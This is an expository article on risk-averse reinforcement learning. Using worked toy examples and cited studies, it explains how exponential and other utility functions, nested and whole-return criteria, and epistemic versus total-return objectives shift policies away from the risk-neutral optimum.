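# Risk-averse reinforcement learning when the transition model is uncertain: how utility functions move policies away from the risk-neutral optimum

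## Decisions under uncertain dynamics

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a trading program learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent usually aims for the highest total reward on average. A risk-averse agent gives up part of that average for protection against bad outcomes, often using a utility function that gives each extra unit of reward less weight than the last.

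Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives a medical example of how averages can hide harm. An aggressive treatment may have the best outcome for most patients but harm a minority, while a milder one does slightly worse for most but avoids the harm. If the minority is small enough, maximising the average outcome means choosing the aggressive treatment. The choice is harder when the agent also does not know how its environment responds to its actions, because part of the risk then comes from this lack of knowledge.

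### The decision problem

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to the next state. The probabilities of the next states, called the dynamics or transition model, depend only on the current state and action.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions; in the simplest case, it assigns one action to each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Often a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17.

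Even under a fixed policy the return varies from one episode to the next. A risk-neutral agent cares only about its mean, so when the agent knows the dynamics, the risk-neutral optimum is simply the policy with the highest expected return. Trying out every policy to find it is hopeless, since ten states with four actions each already allow more than a million. The Bellman equation gets round this. Write V(s) for the highest expected return the agent can still get from state s. Then

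$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

where R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward and p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads.

Dynamic programming methods solve this equation. If the episode has a fixed length, the computation starts at the last step and works backwards. Otherwise, it can start from any guess at V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, which is called value iteration. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps are enough to bring the error below a tenth of its initial value. These methods work because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the agent can work out the value of the future first and add the current reward afterwards.

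### Chance and model uncertainty

A return can be uncertain because the transition model is unknown or because the transitions themselves are random. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of a navigation system for an automated taxi service that starts each day without knowing which roads are busy. This is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, because one set of dynamics is true for that day and driving around helps the system find out which. Chance, or aleatory uncertainty, comes from traffic lights and pedestrian crossings, which delay the car at random however well the system knows the roads.

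The direct route through the centre has the shortest average journey time, but heavy traffic and a run of red lights occasionally combine to make the journey extremely long. A passenger who misses a train has no reason to care which of the two caused the delay, but the cause matters for the system because it can learn to avoid delays from only one of them.

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a mapping of 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning, gives an even simpler example. An agent in a world without randomness may fall into a hole, but with enough experience it can avoid the hole completely. If the floor is slippery, some of the danger remains even with experience.

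The boundary between chance and what can be learned depends on how much detail the model has. A taxi system that recorded the timing of traffic lights could learn some of what it had treated as chance.

### Holding and updating a belief

An agent that does not know the dynamics can hold a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible dynamics. After each observation, Bayes' rule updates the belief by multiplying each model's probability by the probability of that observation under the model, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. This calculation is simple for a short list of candidate models. When any set of transition probabilities could be the true one, the belief is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which needs only one count for each possible next state. The predicted probability of a next state is its count divided by the total, and each observed transition adds 1 to the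 matching count. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) notes that a common choice without prior knowledge is to start every count at 1.

Suppose the taxi tries a side street that can be clear, slow or blocked. The last column gives the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the probability of "clear", which measures how unsure the agent still is.

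| Trips so far | Counts (clear, slow, blocked) | Predicted probabilities | Spread of belief about "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 |
| One, clear | 2, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Four: three clear, one slow | 4, 2, 1 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Forty: thirty clear, ten slow | 31, 11, 1 | 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 | 0.07 |

The spread shrinks as experience reduces model uncertainty, but the chance of a slow trip remains. If the true chance of a clear street is three in four, the estimate will be very close to that figure after a thousand more trips, and the taxi will still be slow on about one trip in four.

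An agent keeps separate counts for every pair of state and action. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) explicitly states the assumption behind this, that the prior treats the unknown probabilities for different pairs as independent. This breaks one large learning problem into many small ones, but it also means the taxi can't use a jam in one street to learn about the next street.

The starting counts matter too. With a thousand possible next states and a count of 1 for each, ten identical observations in a row raise the predicted probability of that outcome to only about 1%. Yet in most problems an action can lead to only a few states, as *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* also points out. The opposite mistake, a prior that gives the true dynamics zero probability, is worse. As Eriksson (2023) points out in *Robustness During Learning, Interaction and Adaptation for Autonomous Driving*,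 no amount of data can correct such a prior.

### The best policy under a belief

Because the agent has only a belief about the true dynamics, it cannot look for the policy that is best under them. The risk-neutral optimum therefore takes on a second meaning, the policy with the highest expected return averaged over both the belief and chance. Eriksson stresses that this policy is adaptive. Its actions depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards, since that history shapes the belief.

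One way to avoid this complication is to average the candidate models into a single MDP and solve that. *EUBRL* (2025) describes this shortcut as the "mean MDP". It keeps the belief fixed during planning, so it takes little computation but ignores the value of gathering information about the dynamics.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives a numerical example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* An agent has three pulls on two slot-machine arms. One arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability, and the agent considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, which is a Dirichlet belief with a count of 1 for each of the two outcomes. Under this belief, the second arm also pays 0.5 on average, so the two arms would be worth the same if only one pull remained.

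With three pulls left they are not. Say the agent starts with the unknown arm. Half the time it pays, the counts become 2 and 1, the estimate rises to two thirds, and the remaining two pulls are worth 1.333. The other half of the time it pays nothing, and the agent retreats to the known arm, where two pulls are worth 1. The whole plan is worth

$$0.5 \times (1 + 1.333) + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.667$$

against 1.5 for an agent that never leaves the known arm. The difference of about 0.167 is the value of information. A planner with a frozen belief prices both arms at 0.5 a pull throughout and sees no reason to try the unknown one.

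The proper way to count this value is to make the belief part of the state. The result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, a construction that *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) credits to work by Duff in 2002. For the taxi, a state would no longer be "at the side street" but "at the side street, with counts 4, 2 and 1". The Bellman equation keeps its form:

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V(s',b') \Big]$$

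Here b is the belief, P is the transition probability averaged over that belief, and b′ is the belief updated by Bayes' rule after the move to s′. A policy that solves this equation is Bayes-optimal. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents it as the optimal solution to the exploration–exploitation trade-off, the choice between gathering information and using what the agent already knows.

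The equation includes no separate reward for exploration. According to Rigter, a Bayes-optimal agent explores only where exploring improves the expected return over the problem horizon. The risk-neutral optimum in the second sense therefore depends on what the agent expects to learn and how long it will have to use that knowledge. With the same arms and the same belief, changing the number of pulls may change the best first action.

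Learning also slows the agent down at first. In a racing example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Bayes-optimal driver has to drive and brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is, so the first episode takes longer than it would for a driver who already knew the track.

The Bayes-optimal policy is also hard to compute. For slot machines with n arms and h pulls, Murphy puts the number of belief states on the order of h to the power 2n. With ten pulls, two arms give about ten thousand belief states, and ten arms give about 10 to the power 20. General MDPs are no easier, so in practice most methods approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, and the mean MDP is still used as one of the approximations.

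### SAFE, LOTTERY and UNKNOWN

A much smaller problem is enough to show what a risk preference does. An agent chooses one of three actions, collects the payoff, and the episode ends.

SAFE always gives a payoff of 5. LOTTERY gives 0 or 12 with equal probability, and the agent knows these odds. UNKNOWN gives the same payoff every time, but the agent does not know whether it is 12 (the "good" model) or 0 (the "bad" model), and assigns each model a probability of one half.

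| Option | Expected return, good model | Expected return, bad model | Average over the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| LOTTERY | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| UNKNOWN | 12 | 0 | 6 |

A risk-neutral agent values LOTTERY and UNKNOWN at 6 each and prefers both to SAFE. Before the choice, each offers an even chance of 0 or 12, so an agent cannot distinguish them by their payoff probabilities alone. LOTTERY's uncertainty comes entirely from chance, while UNKNOWN's comes entirely from not knowing the model. An agent that plans for the worst model in a given set, as in a robust MDP, would therefore value UNKNOWN at 0 but LOTTERY still at 6.

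The tie also depends on there being only one choice. Suppose the agent chooses twice and the same model holds both times. Trying UNKNOWN first then reveals what it would yield the second time. If it yields 12, the agent chooses it again and ends with 24. If it yields 0, the agent switches to LOTTERY and expects 6. The average is 15, compared with 12 for choosing LOTTERY twice, so even a risk-neutral agent now prefers to try UNKNOWN first.

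Regret is the expected return that an agent loses while it learns, compared with a stated benchmark policy. The benchmark is usually the best policy for the true dynamics, and *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measures a learner by its expected loss against that policy over many episodes. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) observes that an algorithm can achieve zero regret in any single environment without learning, if it happens to contain the right policy. Researchers therefore average regret over a prior or take the worst case over a class of environments. For finite MDPs with fixed-length episodes, Murphy reports that the best achievable worst-case regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times the experience doubles the total loss and halves the loss per step.

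In the single-choice example, an agent that knew the true model would take UNKNOWN under the good model and LOTTERY under the bad one, for an average of 9. Compared with that agent, LOTTERY and UNKNOWN each have an average regret of 3, and SAFE has 4. In each case, 3 of the regret comes from not knowing the model, which no policy can avoid when there is only one choice to make. SAFE's average is only 1 below 6, the best that an agent with this belief can achieve.

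The cautious choice here gives up 1 in expected return to rule out ending with 0. When does a risk preference change the ranking of the three options, and how much does that change reduce expected return?

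## How a utility function changes the best policy when the dynamics are known

An agent that knows the dynamics also knows whether UNKNOWN returns 12 or 0, so the only hard choice left in the three-option example is between the sure 5 from SAFE and the coin flip in LOTTERY. A risk-neutral agent takes LOTTERY, so an agent that chooses SAFE must be maximising something other than the average return.

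### Utility and the certainty equivalent

A utility function U assigns a number to each possible return, and the agent maximises the expected value of that number. A risk-averse agent has a concave U, so each extra unit of return adds less utility. For a random return X, E[U(X)] is then at most U(E[X]), so the agent likes a sure return at least as much as a gamble with the same mean. A convex U reverses the inequality and makes the agent risk-seeking.

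Utilities are easier to interpret when converted back into returns. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure return with the same utility. Under the concave utility function U(x) = √x, LOTTERY has an expected utility of half of √12, or about 1.73, so its certainty equivalent is 3. An agent with this utility function takes SAFE.

The same agent prefers LOTTERY if it has collected 10 earlier in the episode. LOTTERY then leaves it with 10 or 22, which it values as much as a sure 15.4, while SAFE leaves it with only 15. Its choice depends on past rewards as well as its current options, so a planner has to track both. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2014) shows that an ordinary MDP can handle general utilities if its state is extended to track past rewards, though this makes the problem larger.

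Exponential utility, U(x) = exp(βx)/β, avoids the complication. Its certainty equivalent, also called the entropic risk measure, is

$$\mathrm{CE}_\beta[X] = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]$$

with the ordinary mean at β = 0. The risk parameter β is negative for a risk-averse agent and positive for a risk-seeking one. Adding 10 to every outcome multiplies every utility by exp(10β), which raises the certainty equivalent by exactly 10 and leaves the choice alone. Only linear and exponential utilities have this property, according to *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), a summary of the paper that started this line of work.

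For small β the formula reduces to something more familiar. Expanding the exponential gives E[exp(βX)] ≈ 1 + βE[X] + (β²/2)E[X²]. The logarithm of this is βE[X] + (β²/2)Var[X] plus smaller terms, and dividing by β leaves

$$\mathrm{CE}_\beta[X] \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[X]$$

A slightly risk-averse agent therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance. If X is normally distributed, the formula is exact for every β. Otherwise, the omitted terms also depend on the distribution's skew and tails.

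### LOTTERY at different values of β

At β = −0.2, the two outcomes of LOTTERY give exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2.4) = 0.091. Their average is 0.545, whose logarithm is −0.606. Dividing by −0.2 gives a certainty equivalent of 3.03. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| β | Certainty equivalent of LOTTERY | Mean plus β/2 times variance | Choice | Expected return of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
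| −1 | 0.69 | −12 | SAFE | 5 |
| −0.2 | 3.03 | 2.4 | SAFE | 5 |
| −0.05 | 5.11 | 5.1 | LOTTERY | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | LOTTERY | 6 |
| +0.2 | 8.97 | 9.6 | LOTTERY | 6 |

The choice switches near β = −0.057, where the certainty equivalent of LOTTERY is 5. An agent less risk-averse than this makes the same choice as a risk-neutral one and loses nothing. At the switching point the loss jumps to 1, and it stays there as β falls further and the certainty equivalent approaches LOTTERY's worst outcome, 0.

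The mean-variance formula puts the switch at β = −0.056, which is very close to the exact value, but it is badly wrong when β is far from zero. At β = −1, it gives LOTTERY a value of −12, although LOTTERY's return can never be less than 0.

A positive β does not change the policy here because the risk-neutral agent already chooses LOTTERY. If SAFE returned 7, the agent would switch from SAFE to LOTTERY once β rose above +0.057, again lowering its expected return by 1.

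Risk-seeking can help players find policies with a higher expected return. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, consider two players who both receive 2 if they both pick their first action, 6 if they both pick their second, and −10 if they fail to match. If each starts out picking the first action 90% of the time and they take turns improving their policies, risk-neutral players settle on the first action and receive 2. With the risk parameter β above about 0.55, the first player to move switches to the second action, the other follows, and they receive 6. Sinha and colleagues lower β to zero during training, so the goal remains the highest expected return.

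### Planning backwards with exponential utility

Exponential utility is popular for sequential decisions mainly because it allows the same kind of backward planning as the ordinary Bellman equation. Suppose the agent receives a reward r now and a random total Y later, without discounting. The exponential utility of the sum is then the product exp(βr) · exp(βY). The agent knows r when it chooses, so exp(βr) comes out of the expectation.

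The expectation of exp(βY) then splits by next state. Let V<sub>h</sub>(s) be the highest certainty equivalent of the rewards still to come from state s at step h. With the best continuation from a next state s′, the expectation of exp(βY) is exp(βV<sub>h+1</sub>(s′)), by the definition of the certainty equivalent. Averaging over next states, taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\beta V_{h+1}(s')} \Big]$$

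This is the Bellman equation with a certainty equivalent in place of the average. A planner can optimise the value of each next state separately, because a higher value in any of them raises the whole expression, whatever the sign of β. Rewards from earlier steps multiply the expected utility of every action by the same positive factor, so they don't affect which action is best.

Suppose SAFE and LOTTERY are available inside a room. Trying to enter gives a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. If it fails, the episode ends with no further reward. The agent can instead stay outside and receive a certain reward of 3. A risk-neutral agent values being in the room at 6 and trying to enter at −1 + 0.8 × 6 = 3.8, so it tries to enter.

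With β = −0.2, the agent works backward from the last decision, where it would take SAFE, and values the room at 5. For the attempt, it computes 0.8 exp(−1) + 0.2 exp(0) = 0.494, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 3.52. Subtracting 1 for making the attempt leaves 2.52, so the agent stays outside and gives up 0.8 in expected return.

Howard and Matheson (1972) introduced this approach in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They used value iteration for processes of finite length and developed a form of policy iteration for processes that never end. To evaluate a fixed policy in a never-ending process, they build a matrix whose entry for a move from state i to state j is the probability of the move times exp(β × its reward). If λ is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, the certainty equivalent grows by (1/β) log λ per step in the long run. An agent that plays LOTTERY forever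 has only one state, so the matrix is the single number 0.545 and the growth is 3.03 per step. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy this way and choosing, in each state, the action with the highest certainty equivalent.

### Discounting the whole return or each step

With a discount factor γ below 1, there are two ways to apply exponential utility, and they can lead to different policies. The agent can take the certainty equivalent of the whole discounted return. A gamble between 0 and 12 at step h then changes the total by only 12γ<sup>h</sup>, and an agent with exponential utility is almost risk-neutral about small gambles. At step h it behaves as though its risk parameter were βγ<sup>h</sup>:

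$$V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta_{h+1}} \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\beta_{h+1} V_{h+1}(s')} \Big], \qquad \beta_h = \beta\gamma^h$$

Risk aversion therefore fades with time. Suppose an agent with β = −0.2 and γ = 0.95 chooses between SAFE and LOTTERY at every step, forever. It takes SAFE for the first 25 steps. By then its effective risk parameter has shrunk to −0.055, past the switching point, so it takes LOTTERY from then on, even though the options haven't changed. *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (Jaquette, 1976) had already shown that the best policies under exponential utility need not be stationary, so the best action in a given state can change over time.

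The nested criterion keeps β fixed and applies the certainty equivalent afresh at every step:

$$U(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\beta U(s')} \Big]$$

*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026) proves that each application of the right-hand side multiplies errors by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration. The equation therefore has a unique solution, and the best policy is stationary. In the repeated choice, the nested agent takes SAFE every time. Its expected discounted return is 100, compared with 105.5 for the agent whose caution fades and 120 for the risk-neutral optimum.

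The nested criterion is simpler to compute and behaves more consistently over time, but its values are harder to interpret. With the same β and γ, a ticket that pays 12 or 0 with equal probability in ten steps' time is worth 2.35 under the nested criterion if the draw is at the first step and 1.82 if it is at the last. The whole-return criterion gives both tickets a value of 2.40 because their returns have the same distribution. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that the gap between the two criteria shrinks in proportion to β as β approaches zero. Without discounting, the gap disappears because the two recursions become the same.

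The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* refer to Whittle's discussion of why whether an agent should become less cautious over time depends on how one interprets discounting. If γ represents a real preference for earlier rewards, the stakes of a distant gamble are small, and it makes sense for caution to fade. If γ only keeps an infinite sum finite, the agent has little reason to become less cautious.

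Another way to build caution into each step appeared in the early 2000s. It was developed for learning from experience, because exponential utility offered no obvious learning rule that worked without a model of the dynamics. Many reinforcement-learning methods adjust their value estimates using the temporal difference, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got, including the estimated value of the next state. The risk-averse version multiplies this gap by 1 + κ when the outcome is worse than expected and by 1 − κ when it is better, for some κ between 0 and 1. For LOTTERY the estimate settles at 6(1 − κ), so the agent switches to SAFE once κ exceeds one sixth.

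### All the best policies as β varies

The three-option example has one switching point, but a larger problem can have many, and solving the recursion for a few β values might miss some. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, compute all the switching points for undiscounted problems of fixed length. Their "optimality front" contains every policy that is best for some β, together with the range of β where it is best.

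As β varies, the optimal policy switches at only finitely many values. For a fixed policy, E[exp(βR)] is a weighted sum of exponentials, one for each possible return R. With n possible returns, two different sums can be equal for at most n − 1 values of β, and the ranking of two policies can change only where their sums are equal. There are so many pairs of policies that the theoretical limit on the number of switching points is still enormous, but Marthe and colleagues found few in practice. In random one-state problems, the average number rose only from 1.25 to 2.36 as the number of actions grew from 5 to 50. They also prove that if the rewards are drawn from continuous distributions, each switching point almost surely changes just one action, in one state at one time step.

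The algorithm finds the switching points by working backwards from the last time step. In each state it starts at β = 0 and computes ΔU, the gap in certainty equivalent between the best action and the runner-up. Certainty equivalents change gradually with β, so a large gap guarantees that the best action stays best over some distance in β. If ΔR is the range of possible returns, this distance is 8ΔU/ΔR² from β = 0 and |β|ΔU/ΔR from any other β. The algorithm jumps that far and computes the gap again. Close to a switching point the jumps become tiny, so it moves by a fixed minimum step until the best action changes. Switching points from later time steps carry over to earlier ones.

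For SAFE and LOTTERY, the gap at β = 0 is 1 and the range is 12, so the first jump goes to −8/144 = −0.0556. Two more steps of 0.001 place the switching point between −0.0566 and −0.0576. A search that used steps of 0.001 from the start would need nearly sixty. In their own two-action example, Marthe and colleagues needed 22 evaluations, compared with 800 for a regular grid.

In one of the paper's test problems, the agent has 15 steps to reach a goal near a cliff on a small grid. Falling gives a reward of −0.5, and reaching the goal gives between 0.5 and 1, with more for arriving early. Some moves go in a random direction; the paper gives the probability as 0.3 in one place and 0.1 in another. At β = 10 the agent walks along the edge, and at β = −5 it takes a longer route. At β = −10 it stays away from the cliff and doesn't try to reach the goal.

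This last result follows from the utilities. At β = −10, a fall contributes exp(5) = 148 to the average that the agent wants to keep low, while never arriving contributes 1 and reaching the goal almost nothing. An attempt is therefore worse than staying put if the chance of a fall is above about 0.7%. At β = −5, this threshold is about 8%. Strong risk aversion can thus lead an agent to abandon its task.

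### Using the list for other measures of risk

People are more likely to ask for a low probability of ending below some threshold T, or for a high conditional value at risk (CVaR), than to state their attitude to risk as a value of β. CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. The best policy for either goal usually depends on the rewards collected so far, much as it did for the square-root agent, so exact planning takes a lot of computation.

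Exponential utility provides a bound on both. For negative β, exp(β(R − T)) is at least 1 whenever R is at or below T, and it is positive otherwise. Its average therefore can't be smaller than the probability of missing the threshold:

$$\Pr(R \le T) \;\le\; e^{-\beta T}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

A similar argument shows that CVaR at level α is at least CE<sub>β</sub>[R] − (log α)/β. A planner can choose the policy and β that give the best bound, but Marthe and colleagues found it works better to compute the optimality front once, measure the actual threshold probability or CVaR of each policy on it, and choose the best one.

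The test used a shop that can hold ten items and reorders over ten periods with random demand. The front contained 20 policies for β at or below zero. In the table, each entry for the front comes from the policy that does best on that column's measure. The thresholds are fractions of the highest achievable expected return.

| Method | Chance of ending at or below a quarter | Chance of ending at or below half | CVaR, worst 5% |
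|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral optimum | 0.011% | 0.57% | 31.45 |
| Best policy on the front | 0.0013% | 0.33% | 32.54 |
| Nested version of the same measure | 0.15% | 100% | 30.00 |
| Best possible, using past rewards | 0.00006% | 0.08% | not given |

Choosing a policy from the front cuts the chance of a very bad result by a factor of nine, but that chance was already about one in nine thousand. It improves CVaR by about 3.5%. Policies that take past rewards into account can do much better on the threshold probabilities, so exponential utility provides only part of the protection available in this problem. The nested methods do worse than ignoring risk, and the nested policy always fails at the higher threshold.

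In the cliff problem, the best policy on the front lowers the chance of a fall from 4.5% to 3.7%, and no policy can do better. Past rewards matter less there because the agent receives nothing until it falls or reaches its goal. The comparisons for both problems show the benefit of caution but not how much return it gives up, because they omit the expected return of the policies chosen from the front.

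### Larger problems

Large problems have too many states to work through them all. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates many possible futures from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. It uses the whole-return recursion, with risk parameter βγ<sup>h</sup> at step h, and its estimates provably converge to the optimal value. On two problems small enough to solve exactly, it came close to the exact answer in 18 of 19 configurations.

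Their largest test is a robot that packs groceries at a checkout, using few bags while trying not to crush fragile items or spill liquids. Santos and colleagues minimise costs, so their positive β corresponds to a negative β here. In 500 episodes, the robot had 40 accidents (uncertainty range 30 to 50) at β = −1 and 7 (3 to 11) at β = −25. The ranges are far apart, so the change in behaviour is clear. Crushed items fell from 17 to 1 and spills from 23 to 6. An older type of tree search that tracks accumulated cost did about equally well, with 40 and 5 accidents, so the benefit seems to come more from the objective than from the new search method. The accident counts don't include the extra bags that a more careful robot may need.

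The experiments by Jonnalagadda and colleagues are harder to interpret because moves in their version of the cliff walk always succeed. An agent that knows the dynamics and picks its actions without randomness therefore faces no risk, and the best route is the same for every β. Yet agents trained with a learning method based on the nested criterion took routes that averaged 17.0 steps at β = −0.01, 15.5 at β = 0 and 15.0 at β = +0.01, and the risk-averse agent stayed farthest from the edge. These differences must come from the learning process, including the random actions that agents take while they learn. Two of the three agents trained for CVaR, a risk-averse objective, took shorter routes on average than the risk-seeking agent.

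The same researchers also trained agents to manage a portfolio of US shares on data from 2013 to 2019 and tested them on 2021 to 2023. The three risk-averse agents, which had negative β, gained 46%, 24% and 22%, while the risk-neutral agent lost 90% and the three risk-seeking ones lost between 50% and 85%. In theory, risk aversion lowers the average return, so a risk-neutral agent that loses nearly everything is a sign of a different problem. Jonnalagadda and colleagues attribute the losses for β at or above zero to heavily leveraged positions that did not carry over to new data. Among the risk-averse agents, the most risk-averse had both the highest return and the deepest drawdown, which does not fit the researchers' description of β as a smooth control over the balance of risk and return.

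### Choosing β

β is measured in units of one over reward, which is a serious practical objection to exponential utility. Suppose SAFE and LOTTERY pay in dollars and β = −0.02. LOTTERY is then worth $5.64 and the agent takes it. If a programmer switches the rewards to cents and leaves β alone, the agent values a gamble between 0 and 1,200 cents at about 35 cents and takes the sure 500. The gamble is the same, but β now has a hundred times the effect. In general,

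$$\mathrm{CE}_\beta[cX] = c\,\mathrm{CE}_{c\beta}[X]$$

so anyone who multiplies all rewards by a positive constant c must divide β by c to keep the same behaviour. Marthe and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that reinforcement-learning researchers often normalise rewards, which helps somewhat. For the same reason, values of β from different experiments aren't comparable on their own. The packing robot's −25 looks extreme next to the −0.2 for LOTTERY, but its costs lie between 0 and 1. Multiplied by the range of outcomes, the two values become 25 and 2.4, so the robot is about ten times as risk-averse, where the raw numbers suggest 125 times.

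Jonnalagadda and colleagues propose a rule for setting β so that a given risk preference produces the same policy whatever the units of the return. The rule is β = ρ|μ|/σ², where μ and σ² are the estimated mean and variance of the return under the risk-neutral policy and ρ is the chosen preference, between −1 and 1. To a first approximation, an agent with ρ = −1 subtracts half of |μ| as a penalty for risk. For LOTTERY the rule gives β = ρ/6, so the agent switches to SAFE at about ρ = −0.34, whether the payoffs are in dollars or cents.

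But under this rule, adding a constant to every payoff can change the agent's choice, which cannot happen under exponential utility with a fixed β. Adding 100 to every payoff raises the mean from 6 to 106 and leaves the variance unchanged. At ρ = −0.1, β then goes from −0.017 to −0.29, and the agent switches from LOTTERY to SAFE, even though it receives the extra 100 either way.

A person can also set β by naming the smallest certain reward they would accept in place of a gamble of realistic size. Someone whose answer for LOTTERY is 3 has a β of about −0.2. The exact value often matters little, since every β below −0.057 gives the same choice in LOTTERY. It matters more in the cliff problem, where the agent stops trying to reach the goal somewhere between −5 and −10. When the dynamics are known and the problem is small enough, the user can avoid choosing β by comparing the policies on the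 optimality front by their expected return and their chance of a bad outcome, and picking one.

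## Applying the utility function to uncertainty about the dynamics

An agent that does not know the dynamics averages its return twice, first over chance within each model that might be true, and then over the models, weighted by its belief in each. A concave utility function can be applied to individual returns before both averages or to each model's average return, and this choice determines which kind of uncertainty makes the agent cautious.

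### Two objectives

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write down both versions. Let m be a possible model, b(m) the agent's belief in it and X the return. Under the total-return objective, the agent takes the utility of every possible return and then does all the averaging:

$$\max_\pi \sum_m b(m)\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(X) \mid m, \pi\big]$$

Under the epistemic objective, it first works out the expected return of policy π under each model, J<sub>m</sub>(π), and applies the utility function to that:

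$$\max_\pi \sum_m b(m)\, U\big(J_m(\pi)\big), \qquad J_m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[X \mid m, \pi\big]$$

The policy may depend on the agent's full history, so J<sub>m</sub>(π) already includes whatever the agent would learn during the episode if m were true. With exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of each objective is (1/β) times the logarithm of the average of exp(βX) or of exp(βJ<sub>m</sub>). As β approaches 0, both approach the expected return averaged over the belief.

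The difference shows up in the choice among SAFE, which returns 5 for certain, LOTTERY, which returns 0 or 12 on a fair coin flip, and UNKNOWN, which returns 12 if the good model is true and 0 if the bad one is. The agent assigns each model a probability of one half. Under the total-return objective with β = −0.2, LOTTERY and UNKNOWN are both worth 3.03 because each is an even chance of 0 or 12, so the agent takes SAFE.

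LOTTERY has an expected return of 6 whichever model is true, so the epistemic objective applies no risk penalty and values it at 6. UNKNOWN has an expected return of 12 or 0 depending on the model, so its value is still 3.03. The agent therefore chooses LOTTERY and gives up no expected return, whereas the agent that chose SAFE gave up 1.

### What each objective penalises

The law of total variance splits the variance of the return into a part from chance and a part from model uncertainty:

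$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid m)\big]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_b\big(J_m\big)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

For small β, a certainty equivalent is roughly the mean plus β/2 times a variance. That variance is Var(X) under the total-return objective, but only the last term under the epistemic objective.

Most real options mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a fourth option, BIASED, yields 12 or 0 depending on the toss of a biased coin. The agent knows that the probability of getting 12 is either 3/4 or 1/4, and thinks both are equally likely.

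| Option | Variance from chance | Variance from model uncertainty | Total-return value, β = −0.2 | Epistemic value, β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTTERY | 36 | 0 | 3.03 | 6.00 |
| BIASED | 27 | 9 | 3.03 | 5.15 |
| UNKNOWN | 0 | 36 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The total-return column is constant because every row has an even overall chance of returning 0 or 12, regardless of where the variance comes from.

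Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe the total-return objective differently. They write that it is "only risk-sensitive with respect to the stochasticity of the underlying MDPs", and they repeat the claim in the published version, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020). UNKNOWN is a counterexample, because the total-return objective lowers its value from 6 to 3.03 even though both of its models are deterministic. However, the objective gives model uncertainty no extra weight, since it treats a belief of one half exactly as it treats a fair coin flip.

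They argue for the epistemic objective on the grounds that in applications such as autonomous driving the system is nearly deterministic, so most of the uncertainty is about the model. But in a nearly deterministic system the chance term is close to zero, and the two objectives give almost the same values. The choice matters only where chance is substantial, and there the epistemic agent ignores chance completely. That agent prefers LOTTERY to a sure 5.99 however negative β is.

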